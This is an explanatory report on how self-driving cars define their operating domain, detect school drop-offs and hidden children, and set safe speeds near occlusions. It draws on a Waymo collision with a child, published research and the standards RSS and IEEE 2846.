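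Most of those combinations are harmless or impossible, so the engineer might look only at small groups of attributes. There are 720 ways to combine the values of two attributes, 7,680 for three and 53,760 for four. Reviewing the pairs would take a day or two. But an engineer who reviewed only pairs could easily have missed the danger on 24th Street, which came from about four facts together: the school, the hour, the stopped vehicles, and the height of one of them.

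The same growth has occurred in real projects. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier analysis that produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios for one limited use, a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. That analysis combined scenes with possible malfunctions, whereas an ODD combines conditions with one another, but the difficulty is much the same.

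Their remedy is to start from what the car visibly does wrong, such as braking too little or turning when it shouldn't. They list nine kinds of fault, from poor lane detection to a defective wheel, that could all send a car into the oncoming lane, and count the result as one hazard. This reduces the number of scenarios because there are fewer kinds of wrong movement than kinds of fault. One scene they apply this to is called "Occluded Pedestrian".

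A developer writing an ODD could borrow the idea and group combinations by the behaviour they require. If the car had only four levels of caution, the million combinations would fall into four groups, and the developer would need rules only for moving between them. This would shorten the document, but an engineer would still have to decide which group each scene belongs in. The method of Graubohm and colleagues has a similar gap, because it reduces the number of faults but not the number of scenes.

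### Crossing a threshold in mid-street

A threshold creates another problem when conditions cross it during a trip. Suppose the ODD excludes streets with more than 10 people per 100 metres. A taxi turns into a street with nine, two children get out of a car, and the taxi is now outside its ODD with vehicles on both sides.

ISO lists three responses when a car is about to leave its ODD. The car can ask a person to take over, but a car like the Waymo has nobody on board to ask. It can move to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means coming to a safe stop. Stopping is often right, but if a taxi stops in the lane outside a school, a child could walk out from behind it. The car can also continue in a degraded mode, for example at a lower speed. Near a school this third response is probably the safest, and it has much the same effect as including the crowd in the ODD with a required speed.

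ISO wants the car to forecast the boundary early enough to respond. That may be feasible for rain, or for school hours, which the car can look up, but pedestrian density is much harder to forecast. To get ten seconds' warning at 17 mph, the car would have to predict the density about 250 feet ahead, and the Waymo had only just come round a corner.

Developers can stop a car from switching back and forth at a threshold by adding a time limit. ISO's example is an ODD that permits heavy rain for up to two minutes. The same allowance would be useless for a crowd, since a car at 17 mph would travel more than half a mile in that time, well past the school. Two thresholds would work better, with the car slowing down at 10 people per 100 metres and speeding up again only when the count drops below, say, six.

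### How engineers write ODDs in practice

For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, for about an hour each, about how they define an ODD. Seven worked for suppliers to carmakers, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for Sweden's transport administration. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, asked four of the interviewees to vote on the themes, and reported the ones that won a majority.

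All 13 complained that there was no standard format for an ODD. They didn't agree on the order of work either. One described starting from what the car should do and deriving the ODD from that, while another started from a rough ODD and adjusted both until they matched. The themes that survived the vote included these:

- Engineers have no accepted way to tell when an ODD is complete.
- They often fail to record their assumptions about the surroundings as assumptions.
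- Phrases like "good weather conditions" have no clear meaning.
- Uncertainty leads developers to start with a very narrow ODD and widen it slowly.

The sample is small, with a majority meaning only three of four people, and most of the interviews took place at one supplier. The complaint about formats also predates ISO 34503, which appeared the following year. The standard should help with vocabulary, but engineers can't use it to confirm that the list is complete. Undocumented assumptions are probably the most serious problem for a school street. An engineer who assumes that a queue at a stop sign contains only drivers waiting to move has no reason to write a rule about it.

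Heyn and colleagues also found that the developers who build the car's functions often have little say in defining the context. An ODD written without them can easily depend on a condition, such as "children present", that the car cannot reliably detect.

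## Recognising a hazardous street when no sign marks it

The signs on 24th Street marked a school zone at all times, including Sundays, when there is no drop-off. To follow a rule about drop-off time, a car has to work out from its map, clock and sensors whether a drop-off is happening. Any of these can be wrong, and some errors leave no trace in the car's logs, so an operator might not learn of them until somebody gets hurt.

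### Maps, timetables, signs and beacons

An operator can take school locations from public records and mark the surrounding streets on the car's map. The map is probably the most dependable cue, because no truck or tree can block it. It fails when a school opens or moves its entrance, or when parents use a back street that nobody marked. The car then drives past at its normal speed and logs no error. The operator could find these unmarked streets by searching the fleet's records for places where cars keep detecting children on weekday mornings but the map has no school.

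Passengers complain when an out-of-date timetable makes the car crawl past an empty school. But if the timetable wrongly lists the school as closed, the car passes the parents' cars at its usual speed, and probably nobody reports it. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about the harmless errors.

Cameras detect a sign's shape and software reads its words. Leaves or glare can hide a sign, but the car can flag any sign that is on its map and missing from its images. Beacons are harder to read, because the car needs several images in a row to distinguish a flashing lamp from an unlit one. Many LED lamps also switch on and off too fast for the eye to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can record a lit lamp as dark. An operator might spot this error when two of its cars record different states for the same beacon at the same time.

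Autonomous vehicles can respond wrongly even to purpose-made warning lights, judging by the federal recall query into Waymo's cars reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The cues also differ by country. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about regional driving rules, includes several national versions of a school-zone scene. The American version has a sign with flashing lights, and the Singaporean one has a crossing guard. The Chinese version, which most closely resembles 24th Street, describes only pick-up traffic at a school gate, and the correct response is to "slow substantially".

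### Crossing guards

A crossing guard is strong evidence that children are nearby, because guards, unlike permanent signs, are usually there only when children are crossing. To recognise a guard, software has to find a person and then pick out a vest, a hand-held stop sign or a position in the road. Interpreting the guard's signals is harder. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which introduced the first public dataset of such gestures, presents a method that locates the traffic controller in the image, estimates their pose, and classifies the gesture from how the pose changes over time.

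*When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites a system that read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in tests that used controlled conditions and a standard set of gestures. The system took about 0.625 seconds, during which a car at 17 mph travels 16 feet. Ordinary pedestrians gesture less consistently. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) reports 87% accuracy on real video when sorting pedestrians' gestures into "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and none.

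When a car misreads a crossing guard's signal, the error is usually obvious at once because the car moves when the guard wanted it to stop. If the car never detects the guard, the logs may contain no record of the failure. For contextual caution, the guard's presence matters more than the gesture. A guard waiting on the kerb with the stop sign lowered is making no gesture but is still a reason to slow down, and a driving policy that received only the gesture would miss this.

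### Children, groups and counts

An ADS with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can estimate a person's height and treat a short person as probably a child. It has to detect the person first, and older research found that camera-based detectors were worse at detecting children. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), all 24 top-performing methods missed children more often than adults. The paper suggests that children are small in the image, move in more varied ways, and are rare in the training images, partly because they are in school during working hours. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and found that the miss rate was on average 20.14% higher for children than for adults. A current robotaxi, with more sensors and far more data, may do much better.

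Detecting partly hidden people is a related problem. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on street images and found that hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A parked car usually hides the lower body of an adult standing behind it, and a large one such as a Suburban may hide a 9-year-old completely.

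The system has no record of a child it never detects, but it does record a child it detects late. If it first records a child at 30 feet, and nothing blocked its view of the child at 60 feet, the detector missed the child earlier in the approach.

The car counts pedestrians by giving each detected person a track and adding up the tracks along a stretch of road. The count is too low when people stand in front of one another, and too high when the car loses someone behind a van and starts a second track when they reappear. Either error can show up as a jump in the count. If the count goes from one to six in a second as the car clears a parked van, the other five people were probably there all along, and the car has already driven past the van at a speed chosen when it had counted only one person.

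Software can also detect groups by clustering people who are close together and moving the same way. This should work well for a class on an outing but badly for children who get out of cars one at a time.

### Parked, double-parked or waiting in a queue

Waymo's 2022 paper *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes double-parked vehicles as stopped in a travel lane rather than in a parking lane off the road. Years before the crash, the company had added tests in which pedestrians came out from behind such vehicles, including one who jumped from the back of a box truck.

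The queue on 24th Street also fits that description, but so does every car at a red light, so designers need a way to exclude queues.

One way to recognise a hazardous street is to time how long vehicles stand still. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025), which monitors city streets from a drone, flags a vehicle once it has stood in a restricted area for more than ten seconds. *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025) counts a vehicle as stopped at first and as parked after 150 frames of video. Timers make sense for parking enforcement, where a brief stop does little harm, but outside a school they miss dangerous stops, because a child can get out of a car in less than ten seconds.

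An ADS can do better than a timer by checking whether a stopped vehicle has a reason to wait, such as a stop sign on the map or a stationary vehicle ahead. This check would exclude the queue on 24th Street, as the written definition of double-parking does.

| Vehicle | Stands in a travel lane | Has a reason to wait ahead | Moves up with the vehicle in front | A child may get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
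| Parked at the kerb by a school | No | No | No | Yes |
| Double-parked by a school | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Queuing on an ordinary street | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Queuing at drop-off | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The two kinds of queue look nearly the same until somebody gets out. An opening door would help to tell them apart, and cameras or lidar can detect one as a change in the vehicle's outline if it is on the side facing the sensors. In Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, the girl used a right-hand door while the Waymo was passing the cars on their left, so the door opened away from it.

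The autonomous car can often detect within seconds that it has mislabelled a vehicle. If a "double-parked" car moves off when the light changes, it was in a queue. If a "queued" car stays put when the car in front leaves, it probably wasn't just queuing. Engineers could collect such cases automatically and use them to improve the detector. This check would have found no error on 24th Street, because "queue" was the correct label.

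The danger came from children being dropped off, which can happen whether or not the cars are double-parked, so a more accurate detector of double-parked cars would not have helped. Over a minute or two, a drop-off produces a pattern: cars stop briefly and leave, doors open, children walk towards the same gate, and adults walk back without them. Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own, and to combine them the car has to store what it detected a minute earlier.

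The Waymo could have collected some of this history on Pearl Street while its passenger got out, but it could have used it on 24th Street only if its system kept a record from one street to the next. Even with a record, the car would be slow to recognise the first drop-off of the morning, before any pattern has formed.

### The region the sensors cannot see

The vehicle can work out which parts of the street are hidden by drawing straight lines from its sensors to the nearest surfaces and treating everything beyond them as unseen. Mistakes often come from height, because a roof-mounted sensor may see the road beyond a low car but miss a small child crouching right behind it. The error shows when somebody first appears in an area the vehicle had marked as clear.

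Some researchers try to infer whether anyone is in a hidden space from how visible road users behave. *Don't double it* (2026) gives the example of a cyclist who slows beside parked cars in case a door opens. Its model uses the observed movements of road users to predict which hidden areas contain a car, pedestrian or bicycle, and where those road users will go next. This would help only if a visible road user was reacting to the hidden one. The cars queueing on 24th Street were stationary, so they would have given the model little information.

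*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats a hidden pedestrian's existence as an unknown that is either 0 or 1. The car keeps estimates of that value and of the pedestrian's position, speed and likely behaviour.

Nobody can check a single estimate from its outcome. If the car estimates a 10% chance that a child is behind a van and no child appears, the estimate may still have been right. The operator has to collect many such cases and see whether a child was there in about one in ten of them. Near schools this could take a long time, and the car will often have driven away before anyone comes out.

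### Models that describe the scene in words

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and a question as input and replies in ordinary language. Developers train these models on large numbers of pictures paired with text, so a model might recognise parents dropping off children without anyone defining a drop-off for it. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this kind of recognition is still unreliable.

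Researchers at Honda ran one of the more detailed tests. Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, started with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and picked out road users who were less than 40% visible. They ranked each one by how much difference it would make to the car's plan:

Gain(h) = PKL(V) − PKL(V ∪ {h})

Here V is the set of visible road users and h is a hidden one. PKL measures how much the planner's forecast of the car's path, given a particular set of road users, differs from its forecast given all of them. A van parked out of the way has a gain near zero, while a pedestrian about to step into the lane should have a large one.

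The researchers chose 1,250 two-second scenes in which hidden road users mattered a great deal to the plan. They asked models what was hidden, what was hiding it, where it was and how urgent it was. Without special training, the best model averaged 44% accuracy across these questions. After training on 1,000 of the scenes, the best averaged 59% on the other 250. Location was one of the harder questions, and no trained model chose the correct direction out of eight much more than half the time.

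The trained models took 47 to 323 milliseconds per scene, during which a car at 17 mph travels one to eight feet. Accuracy is therefore a bigger obstacle than delay, at least for these models. The accuracy figures depend on reference answers written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and the researchers checked only a sample of those answers. Because every scene contained an important hidden road user, the test can't measure how often a model would wrongly report one on an empty street.

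Models can report objects that aren't there. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a model built for driving, includes an example in which two other models had to count parked vehicles on a road that had none. One listed a red bus and a white truck. The other corrected itself for roughly four thousand characters before settling on three vehicles. The developers presumably chose examples that favoured their own model, so these errors may not be typical. But inventing a parked vehicle is the kind of error that would lead a system to detect a drop-off where there is none.

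Other tests found similar weaknesses:

- **Naming the hazard.** *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) gave three models 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. They chose the right category of hazard less than 40% of the time and the right timing between 1.6% and 12.4% of the time. They gave exactly the right set of defensive actions in under 2% of cases, though an exact match is a harsh standard.
- **Using indirect clues.** *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) tested whether a model could infer a hidden hazard from a clue such as the brake lights of the SUV ahead. Some errors came from missing the clue, and others from tying the wrong clue to a familiar danger. In blind zones at crosswalks and intersections, the model made fewer unsupported claims after training but was also worse at identifying the real hazard.
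- **Coping with blocked views.** *VLM-VPI* (2026) was right in 17 of 18 real pedestrian scenes with little occlusion. Its accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower where occlusion was high, which is where a school street most needs it.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms if drop-offs are rare. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 1 in every 200 street passages, meaning one trip along one block, is a drop-off scene. The detector catches 95% of those scenes and raises a false alarm on 2% of all other passages. Over 20,000 passages the results would be:

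| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off scene | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Any other scene | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| Total | 493 | 19,507 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 493 alarms, or about 19%, are correct, even though the detector is working properly. There are 199 ordinary passages for every drop-off, so a small error rate on ordinary passages produces about four times as many false alarms as correct ones.

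Test results can hide this effect. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a fast hazard detector that compares each camera image with phrases such as "hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene". Its designers balanced the test so that about half the frames contained a hazard. On such a test, 98% of the alarms from the imaginary detector above would be correct, even though the detector itself is the same.

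Whether 19% is good enough depends on what the car does when the alarm goes off. If it slows from 20 to 15 mph for 300 feet, each alarm adds about 3.4 seconds. If a taxi trip covers 40 blocks, the 20,000 passages make up 500 trips, and the false alarms add less than three seconds to the average trip. Few passengers would notice, and the car would pass 95 of the 100 drop-offs at the lower speed.

If the car refused to enter the street, or stopped, whenever the alarm went off, it would do so 398 times in those 500 trips because of false alarms. If these were spread at random, more than half of all trips would have at least one. The operator would have to make the detector much less sensitive to keep the service running, and it would then miss more of the real drop-offs. Refusing to enter a street therefore requires far stronger evidence than slowing down slightly.

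Using the detector only where drop-offs are common would also make more of its alarms correct. If it ran only near schools in the morning window, and 1 in 4 passages there was a drop-off scene, about 94% of its alarms would be right. But it would never detect children getting out at a sports ground on a Saturday.

An experiment from the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows how easily training can produce a car that brakes for everything. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) worked with models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. They reconstructed real streets in simulation and added a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, 1.1 to 2 seconds from a collision. They also made a version of each scene with the same vehicle but no pedestrian.

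After five rounds of training, one model's planned paths avoided a collision in 77% of test scenes, up from 39%, and another model's did so in 58%, up from 26%. Most of the gain came from slowing down before the pedestrian was visible. Both models still braked weakly once the pedestrian appeared.

When the researchers trained the first model without the empty twin scenes, it avoided a collision in 94% of scenes, compared with 75% for the matching version trained with them. But its progress in the empty scenes fell from 67% to 22% of normal. It had mostly learned to brake whether or not anyone was there, which would have looked like an improvement in a test with only dangerous scenes.

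The researchers also put the first model into a full-size car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The car passed safely in 4 of 5 trials, compared with 1 of 5 before training. When the dummy came out, the car was going about 6 mph, down from 9 mph, and was 3.6 seconds from the dummy's path, up from 1.9. Five trials are very few, and a version with further training passed safely in only 2 of 5 despite doing better in simulation.

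These models learned to slow down near anything that could hide a person, rather than to recognise a drop-off. In the example drives used for training, the car slowed beside the inserted vehicle both in the dangerous scene and in the matching scene with no person. The frequent slowdowns this caution causes in a city may be tolerable if each one is small.

### What NHTSA asked Waymo

NHTSA is examining how Waymo's system is meant to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas", particularly at pick-up and drop-off times. The public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces the agency's questions, which cover how the cars identify school zones and detect groups of children, how Waymo maps the zones and determines their speed limits, and whether and why the approach varies by location or ODD. NHTSA also asked for documents on how the cars recognise a zone, for example by location or by reading signs.

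Those questions concern places and people, not stopped vehicles, so Waymo could answer them fully without explaining how its cars distinguish a queue from double parking or how they interpret a queue outside a school.

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone, and how many times it had picked up or dropped off a passenger in one. These counts would be a first step towards a real base rate, which would also require knowing how many of the drives through school zones were made while children were arriving. Waymo's answers to all of these questions are blank in the public copy.

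## Setting a speed from what the car cannot see

An ADS can measure which parts of the street are hidden from it, such as the area behind a large SUV, even if it fails to recognise a school drop-off. Engineers can therefore base the car's speed on how soon a person could appear from a hidden area and how quickly the car could stop.

### The stopping-distance rule

A car keeps moving at full speed during its response time, the delay between a hazard becoming visible and the start of braking. At speed v with response time t, it covers a distance of v·t before the brakes act. If it then slows at a constant deceleration a, it takes v/a seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). To avoid hitting a person who appears at distance d ahead, the car therefore needs

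v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

and the highest speed that satisfies this is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

The safe speed depends heavily on the response time t and the deceleration a. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) studied how fast an automated car should pass parked vehicles. They used a response time of 1 second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², which is near the low end of what ordinary cars can achieve. A perception system may need 0.4 seconds or less to classify and track a person, but the car also needs time to act on the result. The table compares their values with more optimistic ones.

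| Speed | Stopping distance with 0.3 s and 8 m/s² | Stopping distance with 1 s and 6.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 1.0 m | 2.6 m |
| 10 mph | 2.6 m | 6.0 m |
| 15 mph | 4.8 m | 10.2 m |
| 17 mph | 5.9 m | 12.0 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 20.8 m |

### How close the Waymo came to stopping

Waymo's two published speeds are enough for a rough estimate of how much slower the car would have had to go on 24th Street. Suppose that the girl's position and the point where braking began are fixed, and that the deceleration was constant. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph then uses a distance proportional to 17² − 6². A car that stops completely in the same distance must start at

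√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

The deceleration cancels out. On these assumptions, a car going just over 1 mph slower would have come to rest as it reached her.

This ignores the response time. If the fixed point is instead where the girl came into view, a slower car also covers less ground before it starts braking, so the answer is slightly higher. For braking at 8 m/s², it rises to 16.2 mph with a response time of 0.3 seconds and to 16.5 mph with one second.

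Such a small change in speed matters because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. At 8 m/s², the first 45 centimetres of braking slowed the Waymo from 17 to 15.9 mph. Another 45 centimetres at the end would have brought it from 6 mph to a stop.

If the car had been travelling 2 mph slower, at the neighbouring 15 mph limit, and had braked at the same point, it would have stopped about 35 centimetres short of her. That 2 mph therefore matters more than you would expect from the injury figures for an unbraked car.

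These figures depend on the accuracy of the speeds used to calculate them. If the car was travelling at 16.5 or 17.5 mph, the calculated speed changes by about half a mile per hour but stays roughly 1 mph below the car's actual speed. Waymo gave the impact speed as "under 6 mph", so the true gap may be even smaller. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the deceleration or the moment braking began, and real brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force.

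A bigger problem is that a slower car would have met the girl at another moment. At 15.9 mph instead of 17 over the 90 feet or so from the stop line, the car would have arrived a quarter of a second later. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in that time. She had already reached the car's far headlight, so she might have been clear of it. With slightly different timing, she could also have been in the middle of its path. The calculation therefore shows only that a small reduction in speed could have prevented contact.

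### Why a worst-case guarantee is too slow

The estimate for Santa Monica starts from where the girl appeared, which the car could not have predicted. In the worst case, a child comes out right beside the car's front bumper, where d is close to zero. The outcome then depends on whether the car can stop before the child reaches its path.

A child hidden 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path who runs out at 3 m/s will reach it in 0.5 seconds. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, it has 0.2 seconds to brake, and braking at 8 m/s² for that long reduces its speed by only 1.6 m/s. The car is therefore sure to stop in time only if it was travelling at 1.6 m/s (about 3.6 mph) or less.

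In general, if x is the sideways distance to the hidden child and u is the child's speed, the limit is

v = a·(x/u − t)

Graubohm and colleagues' rule is more lenient. It limits the car's speed only when a person could get in front of the car before it passes, and disregards anyone who could only run into its side, since even stopping wouldn't rule that out. With the figures above, this roughly doubles the permitted speed to 7.2 mph, which is still very slow for a city street.

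The strict limit might have been tolerable if it applied only on 24th Street. The queue there was probably about 34 metres long, so passing it at 3.6 mph would have taken 21 seconds instead of 4.4. Few passengers would object to an extra 17 seconds outside a school at drop-off. But elsewhere in the city, the same limit would slow the car beside almost every row of parked vans.

Graubohm and colleagues simulated something close to this. Their car passed three large recreational vehicles on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic left it 32.5 centimetres of clearance. They assumed that a hidden pedestrian would walk at 1.6 m/s, which is far from the worst case. Even so, the calculated speed limit fell to 0.46 m/s, about 1 mph, and the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. The car braked almost to a standstill at each vehicle, which they called extremely uncomfortable.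 When they assumed icy roads and sprinting pedestrians, the same trip took 76 seconds.

The slower car could still hit a child who ran faster than 1.6 m/s or climbed out of one of the parked vehicles, a case the model leaves out. Graubohm and colleagues concluded that developers should not decide alone how much of this risk to accept, and that cities could remove some of it by changing the street.

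### More clearance and a better view

Moving sideways is often a less disruptive precaution than slowing down. In the formula above, each extra half metre between the car's path and the hidden child adds about 3 mph to the limit, while cutting the response time by a tenth of a second adds less than 2 mph. For the Waymo's 17 mph to satisfy the formula, the child would have had to start 3.75 metres from the car's path, which is more than the width of most city lanes. A driving policy could move the car as far over as the lane allows, then slow it as much as the formula still requires.

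Extra clearance also improves the view, since a car further from a row of parked vehicles can see deeper into the gaps between them. But if vehicles are parked on both sides of the street, moving away from one row brings the car closer to the other.

The position of the sensors matters for the same reason. In Graubohm and colleagues' simulation, sensors at the front corners had a view past the edge of a parked vehicle before the rest of the car reached it. With sensors only on the roof or behind the windscreen, the car would have had to slow down even more.

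When something blocks its view, a car can creep forward until its sensors can see past the obstruction, then speed up if the space is empty. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) is part of a line of work that builds this behaviour into planning. The planner predicts what the car will be able to see from each position it might take, and favours movements that reveal more.

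Creeping works best at a blind corner, where the car can check a whole side street at once. Beside a queue, it can check only one gap at a time, because the next vehicle hides another gap a few metres further on. The car would have to either creep past the whole queue or keep speeding up and slowing down.

A car can go faster than the worst case allows only if its engineers rule out some of what a hidden person might do, or treat it as unlikely. The main methods differ in what they rule out. Public accounts of the crash do not show which method, if any, the Waymo used.

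### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One way to set the speed is to plan only for reasonable behaviour. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, and one of its five basic rules is to be careful where visibility is limited.

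Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one it is following:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a_acc before it responds, after which it brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping-distance rule.

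The last term makes normal driving possible because it accounts for the distance the front car needs to stop. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose such values because the values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

RSS requires the car to assume that any hidden spot could contain someone moving at any possible speed, unless that would create an "unreasonable" situation, such as a hidden road user moving faster than a limit set for that place. In the example of a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that the hidden pedestrian will not cut in front of it. This assumption accounts for nearly all of the extra speed the car is allowed, but it rules out what the girl in Santa Monica did.

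Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* explains why the company wanted an exception. In its example, a child runs at 10 km/h from behind a line of parked cars, and the car's front camera would first see the child from 0.3 metres away. Even with 5 metres of clearance, the car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s to be sure of stopping, which Mobileye calls "too defensive".

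The calculation seems to contain a mistake. Mobileye says a child running at that speed needs about 15 metres to stop, but its own formula and values give about 5. The conclusion still holds at 5 metres of clearance, but barely.

Mobileye then replaces the speed limit with a test of responsibility. The car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it meets two conditions:

- it did not accelerate during its response time, and then braked until the collision or until it stopped;
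- between the moment the pedestrian became visible and the collision, its average speed was lower than the pedestrian's.

The Waymo would probably fail the condition about average speed. If it slowed steadily from 17 to 6 mph, it averaged about 11.5 mph while braking, and including the response time would raise that average. The NTSB said the girl crossed "at a rapid pace", but a 9-year-old who has just come out from between two cars is unlikely to be running at 11.5 mph. Mobileye's test has no legal force in California, but it is stricter than assuming that hidden pedestrians will stay where they are.

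Graubohm and colleagues noticed the same tension. Under RSS, very low speeds beside parked cars count as too defensive, yet a car might have to drive at less than 10 km/h there to be sure of passing the responsibility test. They also object that RSS mainly addresses blame, and that its designers have not published an estimate of the remaining risk to pedestrians.

The evidence for RSS is mostly theoretical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everybody followed the rules, but a child who runs into the road isn't following them. Mobileye also applied the rules to a list of common crash types from NHTSA and argued that they assign blame in a way that matches human judgement. That exercise can't show how often a car using RSS would hit someone.

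### What counts as foreseeable

Engineers from several companies later tried to agree on what a car may assume, whichever formula it uses. In April 2022 the engineering body IEEE published the resulting standard, IEEE 2846, which requires developers to consider what other road users might foreseeably do. In an overview of the near-final draft, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

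Jack Weast, who led the working group, said in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group had to give up "the idea of perfect safety". He said perfect safety would limit cars to 5 mph or less. That is close to the worst-case speed for the child 1.5 metres away.

For each of several common scenarios, the draft lists the properties of other road users that a developer must put a limit on, such as a pedestrian's speed or how sharply they can turn. It gives these limits as symbols and leaves the numbers to the developer. IEEE also collected pedestrian speeds measured in earlier research, and these vary widely. The table applies some of them to a car passing 1.5 metres from a hidden pedestrian, with the same response time and braking as before.

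| Assumed speed of the hidden pedestrian | Highest speed from which the car is sure to stop in time |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, an average walking speed | 12.5 mph |
| 1.6 m/s, the value used by Graubohm and colleagues | 11.4 mph |
| 3 m/s, the running child in the worked example | 3.6 mph |
| 4 m/s, the fastest jogging speed in IEEE's list | 1.3 mph |
| 12.4 m/s, the fastest running speed in IEEE's list | None |

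The last figure is about Usain Bolt's top speed, so a developer can reasonably leave it out. Choosing between 1.5 and 3 m/s is much harder, because both speeds are common among children and the choice changes the car's speed by almost 9 mph. Two developers could follow the standard equally well and have their cars pass the same queue at very different speeds.

The draft's scenarios don't fit 24th Street well either. The one about hidden road users is set at an intersection, and the one about pedestrians crossing involves a crosswalk, whereas the girl crossed in the middle of a block. IEEE describes its scenarios as building blocks rather than a complete list, so a developer could combine them, but would have to think to do it.

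The working group has since added a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, which describes ways to choose the missing values for a particular ODD, according to the group's web page, IEEE's *WG*. A developer could use it to justify assuming that children run near schools at drop-off and that pedestrians walk elsewhere. The group has also completed an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025. Errors in perception and prediction remain outside the standard's scope, and IEEE warns that following the standard does not guarantee a safe system. The standard sets no pass mark for any scenario, so there are no test results to compare.

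### Reachable sets for hidden road users

The methods so far set limits on what a hidden person might do. A reachable set turns those limits into a region on the car's map. It contains every position and speed that a road user could reach within a given time, starting from where they might be now. To be safe against all of these possibilities, the car plans a path outside the region.

The planner first treats every hidden space as possibly occupied. It expands this region at the highest speed it assumes hidden road users could move, and removes any part that the sensors find empty. A space the car has just seen empty counts as possibly occupied again only once somebody could have walked or driven into it. This lets the car drive somewhat faster than if it had to assume that a person could suddenly appear in a place it has just checked.

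That reasoning has a weakness outside a school. The girl in Santa Monica got out of a car, so she could have appeared in an empty space beside the queue without walking there from elsewhere. A planner would need to treat every stopped car with passengers as a place where a pedestrian can appear.

Reachable sets also depend on which behaviours the designers exclude. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes earlier work that excludes any behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame. This might exclude a child running out in the middle of a block, in which case the guarantee would not cover her.

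Newer planners are designed to avoid the sudden braking that these methods can cause. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that computes two paths from the same starting point, one to make progress and one to fall back on.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) developed a similar idea further in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*. They were partly responding to three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which Waymo cars hit road users hidden by a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV.

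The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds. It keeps a branch only if the branch avoids collisions when things go as expected and nobody emerges. The branch must also end in a state from which the car could brake safely whatever hidden road users did, within the assumed limits. The planner then picks the remaining branch that scores best on comfort and closeness to the desired speed. If no branch meets both conditions, the car carries out the emergency stop it checked in the previous round.

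In simulation, the car drove at about 31 mph towards the crest of a hill, where its view shrank from 50 to 15 metres. They compared three versions of the planner:

- **Without hidden road users.** The car kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest.
- **With a separate safety check.** The car drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. When the road was clear, it accelerated sharply until the check stepped in again.
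- **With the new planner.** The car slowed down early and smoothly, and could still stop when the stationary car was there.

The improvement comes from planning for what the car will be able to see next. The planner predicts that the view will shrink at the crest, so the car slows down before the shorter view forces it to.

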